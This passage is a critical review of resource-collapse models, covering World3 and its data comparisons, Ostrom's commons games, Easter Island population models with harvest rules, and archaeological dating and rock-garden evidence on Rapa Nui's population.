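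*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint posted in March, examines the values behind this design. It argues that the twelve scenarios form a hierarchy in which the world avoids collapse only through coordinated global control of population, capital and pollution. Since the model leaves out ownership and rivalry between countries, ecological limits look like a management problem that everyone shares equally. Some of this is unavoidable in a one-region model, which can't represent a few countries acting first. The argument explains why World3 offers so few ways to avoid collapse, but it doesn't bear on whether the collapse runs are right.

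### Early critics and the modellers' replies

In 1972 Robert Boyd published a note in *Science* on World2. He added a stock of technology that grows over time and offsets the damage from scarcity and pollution, as a technological optimist would expect. The crash disappeared and living standards kept rising, so World2 could produce either outcome, depending on the modeller's assumptions about technology.

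A research unit at the University of Sussex followed with *Models of Doom* (1973), a critique of *The Limits to Growth*. The economist William Nordhaus also criticised World2 that year. Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, report that the Sussex group and Nordhaus both varied the rate of technical progress, and that small changes were enough to alter the model's behaviour and even remove the collapse.

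The rate of improvement matters because continued growth eventually cancels a one-time gain. The MIT group represented better technology mostly as a single step, such as cutting resource use per unit of output to a quarter in 1975. If output then grows by 4 per cent a year, it quadruples in about 35 years, and total resource use returns to its level before the cut. If resource use per unit instead falls by 4 per cent every year, total use never rises. The disagreement is therefore about whether improvements can keep pace with growth or will eventually run into physical limits, and running the model can't settle that.

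In their "Response to Sussex", the MIT group said they had built technology into every relationship in the model but had left out technologies that were not yet feasible. They were uneasy about making society's future depend on inventions whose side effects nobody could assess. Excluding such technologies is reasonable for planning, but it biases a forecast, because some of the next century's technologies will certainly be ones nobody has invented yet. The group later moved somewhat closer to their critics' position. The 2004 version of World3 has a technology sector that adapts to conditions, and its run with the most optimistic technology ends in a moderate decline instead of a collapse.

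Economists also objected to the absence of prices. In World3, resource use per person depends on how rich people are, not on how scarce the resource is. In a market, scarcity would raise the price, and buyers would use less or switch to something else. Nordhaus said the assumptions treated humanity as "a population of insentient beings". Defenders of the model reply that governments have often kept prices from having this effect, for instance by subsidising fossil fuels. This reply is stronger for pollution than for metals, because mine owners can charge for ore, while usually nobody charges for polluting the air.

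In *World dynamics: measurement without data*, Nordhaus (1973) claimed that "not a single relationship or variable" in Forrester's model came from empirical work. As evidence, he plotted birth rates against national income for several countries, and the data did not match what he took to be Forrester's assumption. In *The debate on World dynamics*, Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation out of the model and held everything else constant, although food, crowding and pollution also differ between real countries. When they ran the whole model, births fell as income rose, roughly as in the data.

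Forrester and his colleagues were right about that test. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the model, also notes in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018) that Nordhaus (1992) later softened the charge, acknowledging that the MIT group had apparently calibrated some of their equations to data. But a sound birth-rate equation doesn't affect the finding about technical progress, which concerns a different part of the model.

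Wendy Allen reviewed the dispute for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975). She concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated the model's usefulness for policy.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some of these objections concern the model's parameters and others concern its structure. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right number to put into an equation, such as the size of the world's resource stock. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right equations, for example whether resource use should respond to price. Running the model with many different numbers explores only parameter uncertainty.

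Hayes translated World3 line by line into another programming language and found that most of its equations reflect the modelers' choices. Only 12 of the roughly 150 equations track stocks, and only 21 set flows. These must follow accounting rules, such as the rule that population changes only through births and deaths. The rest carry information from one part of the model to another and could take almost any form. For instance, food, health services, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy, and the MIT group multiplied the four effects together but could just as easily have added them. With addition, a total loss of health services would only remove their benefit. With multiplication, it would reduce life expectancy to zero, so the program also keeps life expectancy between 20 and 80 years.

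The model also has more than 400 constants. Several studies from the 1970s onwards found that relatively small changes to some of them alter a run considerably. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, repeated such tests in 2013 and found that the runs still overshot and collapsed. His result is compatible with the Sussex result because he changed numbers in the existing equations, while yearly efficiency improvements add a feedback or trend that the 1972 equations lacked.

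### Comparing the runs with the world

The turning points in the *Limits to Growth* runs come after 2000, contrary to the persistent myth that the book predicted the exhaustion of resources by 1990 and therefore failed. Turner made the first full comparisons with data in 2008, 2012 and 2014. He compared three of the 1972 runs with the historical record and found that the world was following the standard run, in which resource depletion causes collapse, much more closely than the runs with comprehensive technology or a stabilised world.

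Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of the model, ten variables and data up to 2019. She reported it first in her Harvard thesis, which Turner supervised and which she wrote under the name Branderhorst (2020), *Update to Limits to Growth*, and then in a journal article, *Update to limits to growth* (2021). She measured fit in three ways. The first two were the gap between run and data at the latest data point, and the gap between their rates of change at that point. The third was the typical gap over the whole period as a share of the average value. She accepted gaps of up to 20 per cent on the first and third measures and 50 per cent on the rate of change. The thesis counts how often each run came closest, with ties counting for every run involved:

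| Run | Main assumptions | Ending | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources, exceptional technical progress | Moderate decline as technology gets costly | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, and new social priorities from 2002 | Welfare stays high | 3 |

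The two leading runs end differently, one in a steep fall and the other in a moderate decline. Herrington could not choose between them because they hardly differ before about 2020. All four runs fitted resources and one of her two pollution measures about equally well. Where the count did separate the runs, it often relied on the rate of change, which a single new data point can shift. On human welfare, for example, the technology run scored 42 per cent, which was within the limit, while two others scored 66 and 70, which were not.

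In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), written for the Club of Rome, Herrington called the overall fit a testament to World3's accuracy and said she knew of no other model that had forecast so well over several decades. Some credit is due, because the modelers had fixed the runs before most of the data existed. But the fit was good mainly for levels, such as population and food consumption per person, which change slowly.

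Rates of change show a turn earlier than levels do, and all four runs matched them poorly for deaths and food, where a collapse would hurt people. By the late 2010s the world death rate was rising in all four runs but not in reality. Actual food per person was higher than in any run, and the size of the gap in its rate of change implies that food per person was falling in all four runs while the real supply was still growing.

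### Why growth can't test the turn

A model run that overshoots and one that levels off can be almost identical until the limit starts to slow growth. In the Easter Island model, the population crashes if the palms grow slowly but not if they grow fast. Yet 300 years after the first landing, both runs have a little over 600 people, with a difference of about 3 per cent. Even a perfect census of that period would fit both runs, so no one could tell from it which island was heading for a crash.

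Data from 1970 to 2019 are a weak test of whether World3 is right about collapse. Population, output and pollution mostly rose over those years, both in the data and in every run of the model, including the one where nothing collapses. Good agreement with the data therefore supports the model's account of growth. It would support the model's account of the shift from growth to decline only if rival accounts fitted worse, and in Herrington's four runs they did not.

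The MIT group compared their aim with predicting that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without saying exactly when. But physicists are confident about the ball because they have watched many balls fall and know the law involved. The group had only one history of the world economy to study, and had to assume the laws that govern it.

### Refitting the model

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, instead adjusted the model to fit the data. They let 35 parameters vary and compared each run with eight data series covering up to 50 years: population, industrial output, food, pollution, resource use, services, human welfare and ecological footprint. For five of the eight, they compared yearly rates of change because the model's units have no direct counterpart in the statistics. A program varied one parameter at a time, kept the value that gave the smallest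 total error, and repeated this until the error stopped falling.

The published table lists new values for 21 parameters. The total error fell by 18 per cent compared with the standard run, although the fit became worse for food, resources and human welfare. Industry and population again overshot and collapsed because of resource depletion, with the onset between 2024 and 2030. Pollution peaked about 50 years later than before.

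Some of the new values are hard to believe:

| Parameter | Listed starting value | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Life of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Initial resource stock (trillion units) | 1.0 | 1.3 |

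A labour force can't include 102 per cent of the people of working age. The first row is also odd, because World3's normal life for industrial capital is 14 years. At the listed starting value, half of all factories would wear out every year and industry could not grow. The refit probably changed this parameter by about a tenth, not by the 662 per cent shown in the table.

Such values are a sign that the data only loosely determine the parameters. Eight fairly smooth series contain much less independent information than their hundreds of data points suggest, and many combinations of 35 numbers can reproduce them about equally well. Nebel and colleagues found that starting the search from a different resource stock or weighting the series differently led to different parameters. The size of the stock, which largely determines when industry turns down, came out lower or higher depending on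 where the search began. Unlike Herrington, they found that the original business-as-usual run was slightly closer to the data than the original run with twice the resources.

Nebel and colleagues reported that all their variations kept the same pattern of overshoot and collapse, and took this as a sign of robustness. The pattern does survive changes to the parameter values, but every variation used the same equations, with one finite resource, no renewable substitute and no response to price. If that structure tends to produce a collapse, the refitted versions will usually collapse too, whether or not the structure is right. Nebel and colleagues also cautioned that the model's links hold only for the rising part of the curves, because people would rearrange their economic relations during a collapse, and that nobody should rely on the exact timing.

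In January 2026 Berndt Warm published *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* as a guest post on Bardi's blog. He reran the refitted model, which predicted that industrial output would slump by 2025 at the latest, but world motor vehicle production, his stand-in for industry, had not slumped. Warm blamed the data from the Covid years, changed a single parameter, and got the best match with a resource stock of 1.55 trillion units instead of 1.3 trillion. That put the industrial peak at about the present. He admitted that three different stock sizes fitted the vehicle figures, and that only data from 2026 to 2028 might show which was right.

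Vehicle production is a narrow proxy for all industry, and Warm worked alone on one parameter, so his new date carries little weight, but how he reached it is more informative. By his reading, industry peaked around 2010 in the 1972 standard run and around 2018 in the version from the group's technical report, and the 2023 refit placed the peak in about 2023. If a modeller can answer each missed date by enlarging the resource stock, the model can survive any number of them. To test the model properly, modellers would have to fix the parameters beforehand, say which later observations would count against it, and compare it with a rival that has different equations.

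Rival models with different structures give different futures. In the 1970s, a team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina built a model around meeting basic needs, and the economist Wassily Leontief built one for the United Nations based on the flows of goods between industries. Both groups concluded that the world could avoid collapse. These conclusions also depended partly on their assumptions, including plenty of unused farmland in Leontief's model and steady technical progress in Bariloche's.

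Two later models in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth* also show decline without a sharp collapse. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, used a different model for a 2012 forecast in which world consumption and output stagnate around the middle of the century and then decline, without overshoot and collapse. Earth4All, a model that its developers released for the book's fiftieth anniversary, divides the world into regions and tracks inequality and social tension. In its pessimistic scenario, "Too little too late", climate damage worsens and well-being falls, but the main variables do not drop sharply as they do in World3's best-known runs.

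## What changes when people in the models can make rules

None of the models described so far lets its people agree to take less. Elinor Ostrom (1990) argued in *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, that such omissions become dangerous when governments base policy on a model. Analysts have to hold some things fixed to get an answer, but problems arise when readers assume that those things are also fixed in the world unless an outside authority changes them.

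Her main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners are questioned separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both confessed. The district attorney sets the terms, and the prisoners can't change them from jail, but people who share a pasture are often free to change the rules for using it.

Ostrom thought such models explained very well how sensible people can produce a result that none of them wants. But she objected that analysts noticed one or two similarities between a village pasture and a model and then assumed the rest matched. She reported that several governments nationalised village forests on the assumption that villagers could not look after them, then employed too few foresters to enforce the new regulations. Forests that had been common property became, in practice, open access.

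### Ostrom's herder games

Ostrom used a series of small games to show how much depends on the rules. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a certain number of animals. Each can graze half that number or overgraze. The table gives their profits in each game.

| Version | Both restrain | One overgrazes | Both overgraze | What a self-interested herder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10 each | 11 for him, −1 for the other | 0 each | Overgrazes |
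| An enforcer who is always right fines overgrazers 2 | 10 each | 9 for him, −1 for the other | −2 each | Restrains himself |
| The same fine, but the enforcer is right 70% of the time | 9.4 each | 9.6 for him, −1.6 for the other | −1.4 each | Overgrazes |

Without rules, each herder gets 1 more from overgrazing than from restraint, whatever the other does (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −1). So both overgraze and get 0. A reliable fine of 2 for overgrazing outweighs that gain, so both restrain themselves.

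The third version has the same fine, but the enforcer now misses 30 per cent of overgrazers and wrongly fines 30 per cent of those who restrained themselves. The expected fine is 1.4 for a herder who overgrazes and 0.6 for one who doesn't. That difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 a herder gains by overgrazing, so both overgraze. They end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than with no government. Ostrom calculated that the enforcer must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for a fine of 2 to deter overgrazing.

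That threshold depends on the size of the fine. Restraint is the better choice whenever the fine, multiplied by the gap between the two chances of being fined, exceeds 1. If the enforcer is right 70 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.4, so a fine of 3 is enough. Honest herders would then lose an average of 0.9 to undeserved fines, which is still much better than overgrazing. The third version therefore shows that a careless enforcer can make things worse, though one who imposes larger fines might not.

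In Ostrom's last game, the herders can negotiate before they put any animals on the meadow. They can sign a contract to share the grazing equally and split the cost of an enforcer, and it takes effect only if both agree. If enforcement costs each of them 2, each makes 8. A herder who refuses to sign gets at worst the 0 he would have had without the contract, so both will sign as long as each one's share of the cost is below 10.

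She argued that such contracts have an advantage over distant regulation. The herders use the same meadow every year, know roughly how many animals it can support and can see each other's herds, so they have both the information and the motive to report cheating. A regulator has to hire monitors and then make sure they do their job. Outsiders may also overlook such arrangements because they assume that rules are enforced only by governments.

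But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the enforcer in the contract game never makes a mistake, while the government in the third version makes one 30 per cent of the time. A hired enforcer with the same error rate and the same fine would fail for the same reason, though the herders could refuse to renew his contract. Ostrom gave good reasons to expect fewer errors under a contract, but the game includes none. She did say that the contract was "no panacea" and only one option among several, since herders may overestimate how much grazing the meadow can support or let their own monitoring lapse.

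She was equally doubtful of the opposite remedy, dividing the meadow into two private halves. If rain falls on a different part each year, one herder may have no grass while the other has plenty. They would then have to set up a fodder market or an insurance scheme to replace the protection that sharing the whole meadow had given them.

### A harvest limit on Easter Island

The meadow in Ostrom's games is the same every season, so the games can't show what happens if people make a rule late. Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island can, because its forest and population change over time. Brander and Taylor never ran it with a rule, so the figures that follow come from a new, unpublished calculation using their equations and parameters.

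Suppose the islanders harvest as in the original model but together never take more than 120 units of food and wood a decade, the most that the forest and soil can regrow. Everyone gets an equal share, and the population holds steady when each person gets 0.025 units a decade, so the limit supports 4,800 people.

The limit makes no difference for the first 480 years, because the islanders are too few to reach it. It first restricts them when they number about 2,740. After that, each extra person makes everyone's share smaller, growth slows, and the population levels off at 4,800 without overshooting. The table compares this run with the original model and with a run in which the islanders overestimate regrowth by a quarter and set the limit at 150. All three runs begin with 40 settlers in the year 400.

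| Limit on the total harvest | Peak population by 1722 | Population in 1722 | Forest and soil in 1722 (12,000 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 10,000 | 3,800 | 5,100 |
| 120 units a decade | 4,800 | 4,800 | 8,100 |
| 150 units a decade | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,600 |

In the long run the limit doesn't make anyone richer, because the population grows until each person's share has fallen to 0.025 units, the same level the model settles at without a limit. The limit does save work, because food is easier to get from a fuller forest. In 1722 the islanders with a limit of 120 spend about 31 per cent of their time harvesting, instead of 40 per cent.

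In the run with a limit of 150, the harvest exceeds regrowth. In 1722 this run still has the most people of the three, and their number has been steady for centuries. Around 1830, however, the stock falls below the level that can feed 6,000 people, and the population then declines over several centuries to below 4,800. The same thing happens if the islanders set the limit correctly but poachers take an extra 30 units a decade. A mistake of this size makes the collapse milder and delays it by more than 500 years, so a long record of stability would not prove that the rule was right.

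A late limit is much less useful, because cutting the harvest from 250 units a decade to 120 at the population peak immediately halves everyone's food.

| Years after the peak | People, no limit | People, limit of 120 adopted at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 9,100 | 6,700 |
| 200 | 7,400 | 5,500 |
| 400 | 4,500 | 4,900 |

The late limit keeps the forest stock close to 6,250 units, its level at the peak, while without a limit the stock sinks to about 4,700. The population still falls by half, and for more than three centuries it is smaller with the limit than without it. If the islanders tightened the limit gradually, they would spread out the population loss but lose more forest.

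The islanders could avoid losing anyone if they adopted the limit before their numbers passed 4,800. In the model, they reach that number about 560 years after the landing, roughly three centuries before the peak, when 84 per cent of the original stock is still there. Adopting the limit then would immediately cut each person's harvest by 38 per cent. If they adopted it 80 years earlier, when there would be even less sign that they needed it, it would not reduce anyone's harvest at first.

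### Adding hunger and a conservation tax

A fixed limit of 120 is safer in Brander and Taylor's model than a fixed quota is in a real fishery, because the harvest falls by itself if bad weather damages the forest. This depends on the assumption that hungry people don't work harder to get food.

Pezzey and Anderies (2000), in *Some Further Economics of Easter Island*, dropped that assumption. They thought it unlikely that people would go on carving statues while babies starved, so they gave each person a subsistence need, a minimum harvest that comes before anything else. They set it at 0.015 units a decade, 60 per cent of the harvest per person that keeps the population steady. In their model, the islanders spend 47.5 per cent of their time harvesting when the forest is full, 62.5 per cent when the stock is down to 4,000 units, and all of it when the stock is below 1,500 units.

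The extra effort keeps people fed for longer but makes the crash worse. The population peaks earlier, at about 16,000 instead of 10,000, and then falls much further. All statue-building stops from about 1150 to 1650, which means the stock stays below an eighth of its original size throughout. If the subsistence need is above 0.0177, the population booms and crashes indefinitely.

Pezzey and Anderies then added a rule in the form of a tax. Harvesters pay a tax proportional to the value of their harvest, and the islanders share the revenue equally, so the tax changes how people spend their time without making them poorer on average. The tax stands for any social pressure or taboo that discourages overharvesting. In the version without a subsistence need, a tax of 100 per cent reduces the share of time spent harvesting from 40 to 25 per cent.

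The tax rate is close to zero while the island's population is small, reaches half its maximum at 4,000 people and then approaches the maximum. Without a subsistence need, a maximum of 100 per cent removes almost all of the overshoot. The maximum has to be about 300 per cent with a need of 0.015 and about 600 per cent with a need of 0.02. A tax can influence only the harvest that people could do without, so it has no effect on someone who already spends all day looking for food.

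This result suggests that the poorest societies, which most need a conservation rule, would also need the strictest one. But Pezzey and Anderies picked the tax rates by trial and error, knowing when the crash would come, and they said that they were not trying to explain how such a custom could arise. They also pointed out a danger that isolated Easter Island did not face. At its peak, an unrestrained society has far more people than a restrained neighbour, and may conquer it.

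### Property rights and patience

Economists more often recommend ownership than taxes. In *Could institutional reform have saved Easter Island?*, Coats and Dalton (2000) added several kinds of property rights to Brander and Taylor's model and found that different institutions could have damped the cycles of feast and famine. The swings were smaller when private owners had more complete control of the resource.

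In *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, a 2006 review, Dalton, Coats and Taylor attribute the failure of the island's actual institutions to the incentives they created. In their account, Polynesian custom gave everyone a right to consume according to rank, whatever they produced, and chiefs collected and redistributed much of the food, so nobody gained by leaving a tree standing. Chiefs also had a reason to keep the harvest up as the forest shrank, because a chief whose people went short might lose his claim to rule by divine right.

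Private owners would have had a reason to save trees only if they cared enough about the distant future. Economists measure this with a discount rate, the percentage by which people value a benefit less for each year they have to wait for it. In Brander and Taylor's model, a badly depleted forest grows by about 4 per cent a decade, so a unit left standing for a century becomes about 1.5 units. An owner with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year would value that at 0.08 of a unit today, so he should cut the unit down now. If the palms grow fast, with r at 0.35, one unit can become more than 30 in a century, and he should wait. By this rough arithmetic, private ownership protects the forest on the islands where the model predicts hardly any crash, but not on the island where it predicts a large one.

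Good and Reuveny (2009), in *On the Collapse of Historical Civilizations*, modelled four past societies as if someone had managed their resources optimally, and concluded that the collapses "may have been socially optimal". According to a summary of a later lecture by Reuveny, published by the German marine research centre Leibniz ZMT, simulated societies with unlimited foresight and instant innovation still collapsed in almost all cases unless the discount rate was far lower than the rates people use today.

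"Optimal" here depends on the chosen measure of welfare. A planner who values the present highly will accept a crash in three hundred years, though the people who live through it have no say in the decision. The result also depends on whether the planner counts the total number of people or how well the average person lives. Pezzey and Anderies noted that economists have no agreed answer when population size is one of the outcomes. Good and Reuveny's work refutes the common idea that collapse must be a sign of ignorance or missing institutions. It is much weaker evidence about why any particular society declined, because nobody knows how heavily the Maya, for example, discounted the future.

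Ownership of one resource can even increase the harvest of another. Dalton and colleagues describe a model by Simone D'Alessandro in which islanders get corn from land that never wears out and other goods from a forest that can be depleted. When a few landowners receive all the rent from the land, they spend it on luxuries made from the forest, and more of the forest is harvested than under any other form of ownership he considered. If many people share the rent, they spend part of it on corn, and the forest is more likely to survive.

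Adding property rights to these models also raises a technical problem. People in most of these models think only about the present period, as Nagase (2011) points out in *Evolution of population-resource dynamics models*. Nagase recommends including institutions but warns that they must be consistent with the rest of the mathematics. The economic case for private ownership is that owners plan ahead, so a modeller who adds owners without foresight has to explain why they would behave differently from everyone else.

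### Restraint that spreads between groups

In all these models, the modeller writes the rule and everyone follows it. In another kind of model, restraint arises by chance and then spreads or dies out. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, a simulation study from November 2026, places agents on a grid where they harvest a resource, grow and multiply until it can no longer support them. Some harvest with restraint and others don't. "Multilevel selection" means that a habit that puts an individual at a disadvantage can still spread if groups that have it outlast groups that lack it.

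When agents depended on their local resource, the population peaked at around step 25 on average. Agents who took too much ruined their own patch and died. Those who restrained themselves and kept others out survived and slowly expanded into the empty land as the resource returned. At step 100 the population was about 40 per cent of its peak. When all agents drew on a single global resource, every run ended in total collapse, at around step 123.

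The difference arises because restraint on a local patch benefits the people who practise it, provided they can defend the patch. With a global resource, what one group leaves behind is available to everyone else, so restraint gives that group no advantage. An island with one forest and a dozen clans could fit either case, depending on whether each clan could keep the others out of its part of the forest.

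Even in the local runs, restraint spread because the crash removed the agents who lacked it, so it did not prevent the crash. Good rules could plausibly become common this way over thousands of years and many societies, but the process would do little to help a single society in its first boom.

### Why people may not make the rule in time

Brander and Taylor devoted a section of their paper to why the islanders might not have adapted. They agreed with Ostrom that users sometimes reform their institutions and sometimes don't, and quoted her warning against assuming that people will adopt a new rule whenever its benefits exceed its costs. Drawing on her work, they listed conditions that help users reform: a shared and correct understanding of the problem, changes that affect everyone in a similar way, low discount rates, low enforcement costs, and a small group whose members trust each other.

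They thought Easter Island met few of these conditions. Islanders who survived infancy typically lived for about thirty years, and in that time the forest would have shrunk by no more than 5 per cent, which people might not have noticed. Even if they had, a palm took 40 to 60 years to mature, longer than nearly anyone's working life, so those who planted and tended seedlings would almost never have benefited. A society without scientific knowledge finds good institutions by trial and error, and the island had only one boom and bust to learn from.

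Their own equations support the first point. The stock falls by at most about 170 units a decade, or roughly 4 per cent of the original forest and soil over thirty years. The palms' slow growth therefore both causes the crash and makes it harder to notice. The argument about planting is weaker, because under a limit on cutting the remaining trees reseed themselves and nobody has to plant.

But the slow decline depends on the assumption that Pezzey and Anderies rejected. In their version, with a subsistence need of 0.015, the stock shrinks by about 7 per cent a decade at the population peak, or a fifth in thirty years. People would almost certainly notice that, especially if they were giving up statue-building to look for food, but they would have little time to respond. Dalton and colleagues conclude that in a model of this kind the collapse comes so fast that any reform would have been too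 late.

Others doubt that ignorance was the obstacle. Pezzey and Anderies cite the historian Clive Ponting, who thought the islanders must have realised what was happening but that rivalry between clans stopped them from acting together. Ostrom gave similar reasons for failure elsewhere. Users may have no way to communicate or no trust in each other, powerful people may profit from the existing arrangement, or outside authorities may forbid users to change it.

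Brander and Taylor also conceded that institutions varied a great deal across Polynesia, and that this might explain why some islands fared better than others. This is a serious rival to their own explanation, because either better rules or faster-growing palms would let an island escape the crash, and their model can't distinguish between the two.

A rule also works only if the resource can still recover. With logistic growth, even a late limit saves the forest. Nagase describes later versions with a tipping point, a stock level below which the resource shrinks even if nobody harvests it, so a complete ban adopted below that level would fail. In *Environmental crises past present and future*, M. Scott Taylor asked why the standard fishery model so rarely produces a crisis and, according to Nagase, made a tipping point one of three conditions for a crisis.

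A modelled society can collapse even when a sustainable state exists. In one run of their extended HANDY model, Badoual and colleagues chose parameters that allow a steady population, but everyone died before the non-renewable resources ran out. The population had grown so quickly that it destroyed the renewable resources before it could level off. So a society with rules can still collapse in these models, depending on how early people adopt the rules, how close the limit is to what the resource can actually supply, and how many people obey.

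## Archaeological evidence: Easter Island and other supposed collapses

Brander and Taylor fitted their model to the history of Easter Island as archaeologists understood it in the 1990s. In that history, people settled the island around 400, and the population peaked around 1400 and fell steeply before the Dutch came in 1722. Pollen in sediment cores suggested that the palm forest had thinned noticeably by 900 and was gone by 1400. Around 1500 the islanders stopped carving their giant statues, a new stone tool that looked like a weapon appeared, and many people moved into caves and fortified dwellings. In the simulation, the forest and soil reach their low point around the time of these changes, which Brander and Taylor took as tentative support for their explanation. Archaeologists now dispute most of that history, though not the loss of the forest.

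### Settlement around 1200

The estimated date of Easter Island's settlement has moved by about 800 years. In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues date it to the twelfth or thirteenth century. In the *Scientific American* article *What really happened on Easter Island?* (August 2026), Marshall dates permanent settlement to around 1200 and notes that some researchers argue for an earlier, perhaps intermittent presence from about 800.

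This change matters a great deal to the model, because its population takes about 900 years to peak.

| Event in the model | Years after landing | Date if people landed in 400 | Date if people landed in 1200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population passes 600 | 300 | 700 | 1500 |
| Population passes 4,800, the most the island can feed indefinitely | 560 | 960 | 1760 |
| Population peaks near 10,000 | 900 | 1300 | 2100 |
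| Forest and soil reach their low point | 1,150 | 1550 | 2350 |

If settlers landed around 1200, the model would put the collapse it was meant to explain in the future, even today. If they landed in 800, it would put the peak around 1700, shortly before the Dutch arrived.

Starting from 1200 with its original values, the model predicts a population of about 3,700 in 1722, reasonably close to the 3,000 that Europeans estimated. But the simulated population is still growing by about 7 per cent a decade, and 88 per cent of the forest and soil is left, whereas the real palm forest had largely disappeared by then.

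A larger founding party would help only a little. The early population in Brander and Taylor's model doubles every 75 years, so starting with 100 settlers instead of 40 brings the peak forward by about a century. To grow from 40 people to 10,000 between 1200 and 1600, the islanders would have needed an average growth rate of 1.4 per cent a year. Brander and Taylor kept theirs below 1 per cent to agree with research on Neolithic populations. The difficulty applies to any account in which a very large population crashed before 1722, including ones that don't use their equations.

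### Estimating population from radiocarbon dates

Nobody counted the islanders before 1722, so archaeologists rely on indirect evidence. In one common method, they assume that more people leave more charcoal and bone, so the number of radiocarbon dates from each century should rise and fall with the population. Each radiocarbon measurement gives a spread of possible calendar years, and researchers add the spreads from all their samples to get one curve.

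Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, made such a curve from 244 dates. (Rapa Nui is the island's Polynesian name, and its people are the Rapanui.) They found two declines before European contact, in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700. They then fitted a logistic model of human population growth to the curve. With a fixed carrying capacity, the model accounted for 61 per cent of the variation. When they let the carrying capacity change with the amount of palm pollen or with a climate index, it accounted for about 90 per cent.

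The climate index tracks the El Niño and La Niña cycle in the Pacific. It is a fairly weak guide to the island's weather, since its correlation with local rainfall between 1961 and 2015 was −0.34, so it accounts for about 12 per cent of the year-to-year variation in rainfall. Palm pollen fell over these centuries while the index drifted upwards. Two series that each mostly move in one direction can improve a fit in much the same way, so the result is poor evidence about which of them mattered.

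Lima and colleagues presented their findings as support for consumer-resource models, citing Brander and Taylor's, but their own explanation is different. They think a drying climate and heavier land use lowered the number of people the island could feed, and that deforestation resulted from the demand for farmland and was "not a cause in itself of population collapse". In Brander and Taylor's model, the climate never changes and the islanders alone cause the decline.

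DiNapoli and colleagues raised several objections to this analysis. The calibration curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years is steep between about 1375 and 1500. A steep stretch bunches the dates together, and the usual practice of rescaling each date so that its probabilities add up to one exaggerates the bunching. This produces a spike followed by an apparent fall, even if the population never changed. The first decline that Lima and colleagues reported comes at this point. Lima and colleagues had also treated dates from one settlement, Anakena, as if they came from about fifteen sites. They had included about 70 dates from ceremonial platforms, although they had argued that such dates reflect a religious tradition and not the size of the population.

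DiNapoli and colleagues used 201 radiocarbon dates from 47 places where people had lived or produced food to test four models of the same kinds that Lima and colleagues had compared. One was simple logistic growth, and in the others palm cover, climate or both changed the human carrying capacity. For each model, they simulated populations with 250,000 random combinations of growth rates and other parameters, drew artificial radiocarbon dates from each simulated history, and calibrated them in the same way as the real ones. They then kept the 1,000 combinations for each model that came closest to the curve from the real dates. All four models fitted about equally well, and in all four the population grew until Europeans arrived.

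DiNapoli and colleagues concluded from this that their results "falsify claims of a population decline prior to European contact", which is too strong. Simple logistic growth from a small start can't produce a decline, and the other three models can produce one only if palm loss or drought sharply cuts the carrying capacity. People can't use up the resource they live on in any of the models, so the study did not test equations like Brander and Taylor's. DiNapoli and colleagues also admit that they may have too few dates to tell the models apart, and the same noise could hide a moderate dip. They do show that the dates can be explained without a collapse and that at least the first of Lima and colleagues' declines is probably an artefact.

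Both sides cite the same 2015 study by the archaeologist Christopher Stevenson and his colleagues, who dated obsidian tools by how much water their surfaces had absorbed. The 428 dates came from six areas of the island. DiNapoli and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that land use shows no island-wide collapse before European contact. Lima and colleagues point out that land use slowed in some areas around 1380–1430 and again from about 1660. Both readings can be right, since people may have left a dry or exhausted area for a better one.

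### How many people the rock gardens could feed

Researchers can also estimate the population from how much food the island could produce. Sweet potatoes were a staple, and the islanders grew many of them in rock gardens, where stones keep the soil moist, break up the wind and add nutrients. An earlier satellite survey found between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres of these gardens on the 164-square-kilometre island. Simulations based on this survey gave a maximum population of about 3,500 to 17,500, depending mainly on how much nitrogen the soil supplied.

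Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, repeated the survey with shortwave infrared images, which are better at distinguishing kinds of rock and soil moisture. They trained a program on gardens mapped on the ground, and it classified land correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the older survey. It found only 0.76 square kilometres of gardens. They calculated that sweet potatoes from this area could have fed at most 3,901 people, a limit that leaves out other food and so is not an estimate of the island's peak population. The average over different assumptions about soil and fallow was about 2,000 people. Adding half as much again for fish and other crops gave about 3,000, the number that Europeans reported.

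The calculation also seems to contain an error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the table of population figures uses 760. With 76 hectares, the ceiling falls to about 390 people and the average to about 200. In that case, most of the food for the roughly 3,000 people living on the island in 1722 must have come from somewhere other than the surviving rock gardens, and the gardens can't be used to estimate how large the population might have been. If the gardens instead covered 7.6 square kilometres, the population figures would stand, but the area would fall within the older survey's range and would no longer show that the survey's estimate was far too high.

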